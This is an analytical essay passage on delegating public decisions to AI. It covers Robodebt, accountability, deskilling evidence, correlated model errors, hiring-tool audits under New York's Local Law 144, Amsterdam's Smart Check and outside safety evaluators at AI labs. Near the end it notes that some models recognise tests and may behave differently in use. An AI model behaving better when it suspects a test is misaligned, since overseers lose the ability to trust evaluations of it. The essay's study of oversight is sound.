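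A second reply is that somebody can accept responsibility in advance. Employers already pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. If a minister accepts the same duty for a model, claimants have someone to compensate them and the office has a reason to look for faults. This doesn't make the minister blameworthy for an unforeseeable error, but the cleaner needs her money and a correction more than she needs someone to blame. Blaming the nearest caseworker would make that caseworker what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

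Other philosophers question whether such gaps are a problem. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that they do not exist, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Danaher has argued that some gaps may be welcome. When every option is terrible, as when a hospital has too few ventilators, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor a heavy moral burden. That is a poor argument for using machines to stop benefits, because the official usually has a better option, such as asking for a payslip.

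Robodebt did not involve a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the system's calculation was simple division and lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme started. But many people had a part in the scheme, and each could blame somebody else. Engin and colleagues describe this as accountability dissolving among the people who design, buy, run and oversee a system. It took a Royal Commission, with 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents, to work out who had done what. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report on them, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), appeared more than ten years after Cabinet approved the scheme. A government can avoid much of this work if it names the person responsible for a system before the system starts.

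### Taking the task back

A minister may have the legal right to take a task back from a model but be unable to do so because nobody else can do the work any more. There is some evidence from medicine on how quickly people might lose such skills.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

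The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

Other changes may also have played a part. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, and that differences between the patients probably remained. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in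 only 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done alone before it was introduced, which makes it more plausible that a change in patients or workload is part of the explanation. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether doctors can go back to doing the task without AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

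| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The study could have missed a small loss of skill, especially among the inexperienced doctors, because some of them did few examinations in the last phase and all of them had gained practice in the meantime. The results do not fit well with a lasting loss as large as the drop in Poland, although the two studies used different measures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were affected because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once the AI is removed.

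A three-year study of 53 doctors by Okumura and colleagues also gives some reassurance. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), when the doctors worked without AI, those with high detection rates at the start kept improving, and the others did not change significantly.

All of this evidence concerns doctors who had learned to do examinations without AI, so we can infer little from it about people who have never worked without it. If the benefit office keeps its model for ten years, most of its caseworkers may never have assessed a claim without seeing a flag. The office could give each caseworker a few random claims a week with the flag hidden. This would keep caseworkers in practice and give the office current figures on how well they do alone.

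An office can sometimes withdraw a task from a model without having staff who can do it by hand, because it can replace the model with another. Similarly, few people can still calculate with logarithm tables, and this causes no trouble because a broken calculator is easy to replace. But the office will need such staff if a second supplier's model shares the first one's faults, or if a minister decides that the task should not be automated at all.

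### When institutions lose the power to withdraw

An office needs more than skill to take a task back. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, worries about losing the ability to judge whether a delegation is legitimate and to challenge or change it. Yao calls this loss capacity dissolution and thinks it could happen even if the AI did every task perfectly. A caseworker might process claims faster but be unable to explain any of the decisions. Each successful delegation can also remove a chance to learn how to manage delegation, so the loss builds up while the results look good.

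*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar worry to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Officials can refuse to carry out an order, and workers can strike. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them, even if nobody plans this and no AI system tries to seize power. Competition would put any country or company that held back at a disadvantage.

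In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect that AI will spread slowly through most institutions and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. On this view, people remain important because somebody has to specify, check and correct what the systems do. People can also use AI to scrutinise governments, and the right to vote does not depend on having a job.

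This reply is persuasive only if the people who do the checking have the time, skill and authority to change something. Robodebt is a discouraging example because it continued for about three years under heavy criticism, even though anyone could check its method on paper. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns where many small changes could lead, so no study of a single office can confirm or refute it. But it gives a minister a reason to ask, before each new delegation, what the office would need to reverse it, and to fund that in advance.

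### Why delegation needs appeals and a traceable chain

The minister keeps responsibility for the model's decisions but sees almost none of them. Monitoring a sample will reveal common faults but miss many individual ones. The minister does not know that the cleaner's wage was late, and an appeal is often the cleaner's only way to tell someone who can act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

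A claimant also needs to know whose decision she is challenging. Engin and colleagues argue that the chain of authority must lead to the level of government responsible for the service, which may not be the one that built or approved the system. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, for example, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules that apply to AI used in them. A Scottish patient who objects to such a system may find that the government in charge of the hospital cannot change those rules.

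Information also has to reach senior officials. Robodebt's victims could go to a tribunal, and many of them won, but the scheme continued for everybody else. The Commission recommended that the department identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and report them to senior officials. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-instance decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. Publication makes a ruling much harder for a department to ignore, because people other than its own staff and the claimant can read it, and any welfare lawyer in the country can cite it.

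## Distributed decision-making: dividing authority among people and systems

Distributed decision-making depends on the kind of independence the tribunal had in the Robodebt cases. The tribunal was separate from the department that raised the debts, and in numerous cases it rejected income averaging and cancelled them. A minister could not overrule the tribunal or take its task back. A model lacks this independence because a minister can switch it off.

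One argument for dividing authority is that several people and institutions together know more than any one of them. Another is that power is harder to abuse when the people who carry out or review orders can refuse. A technocrat could accept the argument about knowledge and still feed everyone's information into one model, so the argument about power matters most when the model is good.

### Knowledge that nobody holds in one place

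Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning on the ground that no planner could ever have the necessary information, which people hold as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". The cleaner, for example, knows that a wage came late, her employer's payroll clerk knows why, and the tax authority knows only what she earned in the year.

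Hayek thought that market prices pass on much of this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. A benefit office has no such prices, so it has to ask people for the information. A language model could do some of the asking and could read every reply. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to gather information from many people, but it doesn't settle who should decide once the office has it.

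### Three reviewers and one

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a reason in 1785 to divide the decision itself. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, decided by majority vote. If every voter is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right. For three reviewers who are each right on 80% of claims, the possible results are:

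| Reviewers who are right | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% |
| Two | 38.4% |
| One | 9.6% |
| None | 0.8% |

If three reviewers are each right on 80% of claims and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% of claims and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such reviewers, the majority would be right on 94.2%. Three copies of one model, given the same file, make the same mistakes, so their majority is still right on only 80%.

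Disagreement among the reviewers also helps identify the claims they are more likely to get wrong. All three agree on 52% of claims and are right on 98.5% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The office could settle the unanimous claims and have someone call the claimant about the rest.

People may misread such splits as a sign that the system is failing. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. Yet at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time.

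Equal votes work badly when voters differ in accuracy. The benefit office's model is right on 80% of flags, and each caseworker is right on 60%. If the model voted with two independent caseworkers, the majority would be right on 74.4% of flags, worse than the model alone. Matching the model without its vote would take 17 independent caseworkers. Condorcet's theorem therefore gives the office little reason to let weaker reviewers who read the same file outvote a good model. Caseworkers contribute more by gathering information the model doesn't have.

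Reviewers may also take less care if they know that others will check the claim. If that lowered the accuracy of each of three reviewers from 80% to 70%, their majority would be right on 78.4% of claims, less often than one careful reviewer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, see a more general tension between voters' competence and their independence. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

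### How independent are different models?

Real systems fall well short of Condorcet's assumption of independent errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports on three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings. They use the same underlying model with different inputs, and they are right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time.

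Buying models from different companies gives limited protection against error, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' majority vote was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had been just as accurate individually but had erred independently, their majority vote would have been correct on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

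Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. Adding models of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes as the models, which is a reason to keep some people among the reviewers.

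Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so an office that settled every unanimous claim without further checks would settle some of them wrongly.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Today's models are much better than those studied, but that is no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more varied.

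Part of the correlation may only reflect that some questions are hard for everyone. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' errors, so a blind spot that all the models shared would also look like a hard question. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions.

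If every model misreads the cleaner's file, the cause makes no difference to her, but it matters to the office. If the models share a blind spot, a different kind of system might catch the error, but if the file is ambiguous, only more information will help.

### When every employer uses the same model

Using the same model creates a further problem when several organisations make decisions about one person, as Cen and Raghavan's worry about popular models suggests. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 10% of the time, the candidate is wrongly rejected once on average, whether or not the employers share a model. But the chance that all ten reject the candidate is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, and one in ten if they share a model.

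Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that even systems that share only some components will tend to fail the same people. In its experiments, the failures of models trained on the same data usually overlapped more than those of models trained on separate samples. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

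Four years later, a partly overlapping team studied real hiring data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The data covered about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored them with models it had built for each client. It kept the game results for 330 days, so a bad session could affect every application a person made to these employers in that time. Forty-two of the models served more than one employer.

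Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would have produced. In a simulation of wider applications, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, while ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

The study compares this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where the pattern of rejections was close to what would be expected if the firms decided independently. The comparison is limited because the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so the firms had few real differences to agree about. Some of the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may have been weak candidates, and the study did not test whether the rejections were mistaken.

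Monoculture can hurt employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. If they share a ranking, the second firm hires the next person on the list, so errors in that ranking can affect both hires. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm evaluates the remaining candidates independently. They prove that a shared algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it, yet leave both with worse employees on average than if neither had used it. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still be better for both.

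Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work however many algorithms the firms use, though monoculture may change which ten. They also argue that one algorithm could combine the scores of many. In their simulations this worked slightly better than keeping the algorithms separate, but they doubt that such a system would be easy to build in practice.

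The point about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to housing support, because when an office wrongly turns down an eligible claimant, no other claimant gets her money. If every office uses the same model, the total number of mistakes may stay the same, but the people it misjudges can't go to another office for a different decision. Combining the algorithms is a good answer to the argument about knowledge but not to the argument about power, because everybody then depends on whoever controls the combined system.

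### Officials who can refuse

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the legal scholar Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, judges block orders, and administrators delay decisions they oppose. This is inefficient, but it makes it harder for even an elected government to act hastily or tyrannically.

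Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, for systems in which algorithms support human institutions that can still resist. In an "algoarchy", that resistance is gone, and a few people can exercise the state's power without anyone else's cooperation. Better algorithms don't remove this danger, and may increase it by making it harder to argue for keeping people. Employing isolated workers who click "approve" isn't enough either, because they have no forum in which to object.

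Robodebt illustrates how much protection ordinary office work can provide. While compliance officers had to read each file, their working hours limited the damage, even if they lacked the courage to object or did not see the legal problem. That limit disappeared once the system could raise debts without them.

But friction can obstruct good policies. A caseworker with the power to delay an unlawful debt could use it to hold up lawful payments or slow down claims from people she dislikes. Livermore accepts that friction has drawbacks and that more automation is acceptable for some functions, perhaps including procurement in a country with Albania's corruption problems. An office can limit the abuse by requiring anyone who refuses to act to give written reasons that someone else can review.

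Separate institutions can also lose their independence without any change in the law. If a tribunal uses the same language model as the office to summarise the cleaner's file, both may overlook the late wage. The tribunal could still refuse to uphold the decision, but it might not see any reason to do so.

### Delay, inconsistency and many hands

Three reviews take longer than one, but the office can save some of that time by calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 32% of claims. The office then needs an average of 2.32 reviews per claim instead of three, and reaches the same verdicts. Who is harmed by a delay depends on whether payments continue during the review. If they continue, a slow decision costs the office money, but if they stop, the claimant may fall behind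 on her rent.

Different reviewers will also treat like cases differently. Livermore concedes that in criminal cases, random assignment to one judge or prosecutor instead of another can mean years in prison instead of supervised release. Suppose two eligible claimants have identical files. Their results will differ 32% of the time if a different reviewer decides each claim, and about 19% of the time if a separate panel of three decides each. A single model that always gives the same answer to the same file would treat both claimants alike.

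It may treat both of them wrongly. Still, Hedden and Raghavan have a point that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm produces all the results. Tribunal rulings that bind later decisions can restore some consistency, but only on questions brought to the tribunal.

The most serious objection is that nobody may answer for the result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Some of them may have foreseen the harm and been able to prevent it, unlike in Matthias's responsibility gap. Checks can make this worse when the caseworker stops a doubtful payment because the tribunal can restore it, and the tribunal assumes the caseworker has checked the payslips.

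Thompson's answer was to hold officials personally responsible for what they contributed, even if others contributed too. That is fair, but establishing who did what takes an investigation, as Robodebt showed, and a claimant who has lost her rent money cannot wait for one.

### Dividing the work clearly

The office can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what each participant may do.

| Participant | May do | May not do |
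|---|---|---|
| Model | Send a claim to a caseworker | Stop a payment |
| Caseworker | Stop or continue a payment, giving reasons | Change the threshold |
| Minister | Change the threshold and answer for it in parliament | Decide an individual claim |
| Tribunal | Restore a payment | Set the office's general policy |

When roles are divided this way, the minister cannot blame a caseworker for a threshold that flags too many people, and the caseworker cannot blame the model for her decision to stop a payment.

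The office also has to check that its reviewers make different errors. It can run two systems on past claims whose correct answers it knows. If each is wrong on 20% of them and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, the second adds little. A different system need not be less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. When no such system is available, the office may gain more from a reviewer with different information, such as a caseworker who has time to call employers.

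Finally, claimants need one place to complain. The cleaner cannot know whether her payment stopped because of the tax authority's records, the supplier's model or the caseworker's reading of the file. The office that stopped it should accept her complaint, find the cause and pay her what it withheld if the decision was wrong. It can argue with the supplier or the tax authority about the cost afterwards.

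## Audit: checking a system across many cases

If the cleaner complains and gets her money back, the benefit office learns that one flag was wrong, but not how often late wages cause wrong flags. It also learns nothing from claimants who never complain. An auditor can find out how common the error is by selecting and examining many cases, including ones where nobody complained.

### How an audit works

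The auditor needs a standard before seeing any results, or the office can pick one the model happens to meet. Suppose the minister requires at least 75 of every 100 flags to be correct, which is the break-even point if wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as wrongly paying a claim.

The auditor then needs access, and different kinds of access expose different faults.

| What the auditor can examine | What it might reveal in the benefit office |
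|---|---|
| Outputs only | Two invented claims that differ only in the date of one wage get very different scores |
| Training data | Investigators rarely looked into claims from pensioners, so the model learned little about them |
| Code and settings | The threshold is 0.6, although the minister approved 0.7 |
| Deployment records | Caseworkers stop payment on 97 flags in 100 and spend two minutes on each file |

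An auditor can learn how far the caseworkers defer to the model only from the deployment records. An auditor who tested the model only in a laboratory could approve it without learning that the caseworkers don't read the files.

The auditor should draw the sample at random from recent claims, including some that the model did not flag. If the office supplied only claims that had gone to appeal, the model would look worse than it is, and if it supplied only undisputed claims, the model would look better. The sample also has to be big enough to show whether the model meets the minister's standard. If 80 of 100 sampled flags are right, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so the auditor can't tell. If 320 of 400 are right, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%, and the model passes. The office would need a month to produce 400 flags.

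The audit measures the share of flags that are right, which investigators have to establish claim by claim. Auditors then compare that share with the standard and state which claims their finding covers.

Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on the finding. The minister could order that payments continue on all flagged claims until a failing model is fixed and passes a new audit. Without such a rule, the office can publish a bad result and keep using the model. Green's institutional oversight would add a duty before the office adopts the model.

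### The impact ratio

Audits of hiring tools often use a simpler measure, the rate at which the tool selects people from each group. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men to an interview, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove discrimination. Discrimination can also occur when the ratio is above 0.8.

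One problem is that the ratio doesn't measure validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A lottery would score close to 1, and so would a tool that picked the best half of the men and a random half of the women. The women it chose would do worse at work than the men, and their managers might wrongly conclude that women are less able.

The ratio also doesn't show how many people a gap affects. Selection rates of 3% and 5% give 0.6 as well, but among 1,000 women the gap amounts to 20 interviews instead of 200. The ratio depends, too, on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose the benefit office keeps paying 98% of claimants in one group and 90% in another. The ratio is 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold, yet the office stops payments five times as often in the second group as in the first.

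In small groups, the ratio depends heavily on chance. A tool that treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants will still select three or fewer from a group of ten about 17% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.6 or less. An auditor who reports the ratio without the number of applicants could therefore condemn a fair tool or clear an unfair one.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 and became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate selection rates by race, by gender and by the two combined, and must post the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation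 per day.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 has met its obligations under the law once it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results and employers would then choose fairer tools. That assumes applicants can find the results and are able to turn down jobs. Employers don't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires it. No law requires them to disclose how biased their human reviewers are, so an applicant who avoids the software can't tell whether a person would be fairer.

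About five months after the law took effect, 155 students posing as job seekers looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that most of the employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. As with the SCHUFA ruling, whether the law applies depends on how far people defer to a score, but here the employer judges this for itself and nobody outside can check.

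*Null Compliance* is named for the uncertainty that results when an employer posts no audit. The employer may have no algorithmic tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have seen its results and chosen not to publish them. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. A single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit could provide evidence for a discrimination case that cost much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools in the city have ratios that high, but employers with lower ratios had good reason not to publish them, so the published audits are weak evidence about the undisclosed tools.

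The law also makes employers responsible for the audit, though they know least about the software. Most lease it, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the supplier's code and training data. An audit of one large supplier could cover dozens of employers, but the city has no power over suppliers based elsewhere.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances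 of possible non-compliance that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. This is a serious weakness in a system that relied on complaints, because applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In 2026 lawyers were advising employers to expect stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would catch employers that plainly ignore the law, but it would do less about those that have decided their tools fall outside its definition. Reaching them would take a change in the definition or a public register of every hiring tool in use. A register would also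 need to be checked for accuracy. City & State (2026) reported in August that the Comptroller had criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a welfare model, gives more reason for optimism about audits, though less about the model. Other public bodies had barely looked for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

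Smart Check was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed a closer look. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city said it wanted to avoid the harm earlier Dutch systems had done to innocent people, and not simply to catch as many fraudsters as possible. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the systems they use, the model learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application. An employee then checked the applications it picked out. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that none of the 15 was a sensitive characteristic and that the model was an "explainable boosting machine". Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so an employee can see which ones raised the score.

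The model did not use sensitive characteristics, but in testing it still unfairly targeted migrants and men. Other facts about a person can act as proxies for nationality or gender, and the model was trained on past investigations in which officials may have looked harder at some groups than at others.

The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. A common method weights the cases so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Here is how that would work with 100 invented files, 40 of which led to a finding of wrongdoing.

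| Past files | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals, wrongdoing found | 24 | 16 | 0.67 |
| Foreign nationals, none found | 16 | 24 | 1.50 |
| Dutch nationals, wrongdoing found | 16 | 24 | 1.50 |
| Dutch nationals, none found | 44 | 36 | 0.82 |

Investigators had found wrongdoing in 60% of the foreign nationals' files and 27% of the Dutch nationals'. Reweighting makes both figures 40%, so the model is less likely to associate signs of foreign nationality with wrongdoing. This corrects a distortion if the original gap arose because investigators searched foreign nationals' files more thoroughly, but it introduces one if wrongdoing really was more common among foreign nationals, and the files alone can't show which is true.

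The revised model looked good enough for the city to try it on real applications. The register entry from that period lists equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, citing a bias analysis that covered age, country of birth and nationality. In the same entry, the city promised to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens.

The bias had shifted, and the model now unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. According to an account of the project published by the Pulitzer Center, the city found the system neither fair nor effective and scrapped it.

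It is harder to say why the bias changed direction. The weights balanced the groups in old files, and applicants during the pilot may have differed from the people in those files. Correcting for one characteristic can also upset the balance on another. Whatever the cause, the test results on past data were misleading about new applicants, and the city found out only because it tested the system again in use.

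The project failed to produce a fair model, and The Digital Speaker describes it as a spectacular collapse. But the audit worked, because the city had said in advance that it would judge the results and then gave up a system it had spent years on. It also gave several versions of the model and data on real applicants to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, so outsiders could check its conclusions. Few employers in New York have done anything comparable.

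Some applicants faced needless scrutiny during the pilot, which the city could have avoided by running a trial without consequences for them. Scrapping the model also left caseworkers to choose whom to scrutinize, and they may have biases of their own. The city would need to audit the caseworkers by the same measure to know whether applicants are better off.

### Who controls the auditor

Amsterdam chose to publish results that embarrassed it. An auditor is most useful when the organisation would rather not publish the findings, so it matters who pays the auditor, who sets the scope and who can remove material from the report. New York City's Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

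AI companies have recently had to negotiate the terms of outside audits in public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company and assess its models and safety practices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators.

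The terms of outside evaluation differ a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | A handful of models, selected evaluations and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
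| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Few, though Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| If they disagree | METR can question a redaction in public | Transluce can go to a board committee and can report that restrictions affected its conclusions |

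Neither company pays these evaluators a fee. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which also helps its other research. An evaluator can therefore have something to lose even if it receives no money. Reuters points out that the companies also choose their evaluators.

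OpenAI's terms drew more criticism, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve assessors' staff and, in some cases, choose which employees they talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

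Screening visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest is ordinary caution, but controlling whom they interview is more damaging, because the people a company wants to keep away from an auditor may be the ones who know about a problem. According to TheZvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

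Even when a company gives an auditor generous access, it may redact the auditor's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project from the embedded programme, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to speed up.

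Even if McCandlish is right about the competitors, a reader who can't see the evidence has to defer to METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less reason to flatter Anthropic, but the reader still needs grounds for trusting METR. One remedy is to show the full report to someone else who can act on it. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can pressure OpenAI but belongs to the same organisation. A benefit office could do better by giving the complete file to parliament's own auditors.

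Independence does not help much if nobody has agreed what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing the most advanced AI systems is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether they might undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Some models now often identify a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Auditing a benefit office's decisions is easier, because investigators can find out whether a claimant was eligible.

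### What an audit can license

Suppose an independent auditor examines 400 flags on claims from employees and finds that 320 were right. Caseworkers then have good reason to defer to the flag on similar claims, but not on claims from the self-employed, which the auditor did not test. If the supplier updates the model or the benefit rules change, the office needs a new sample.

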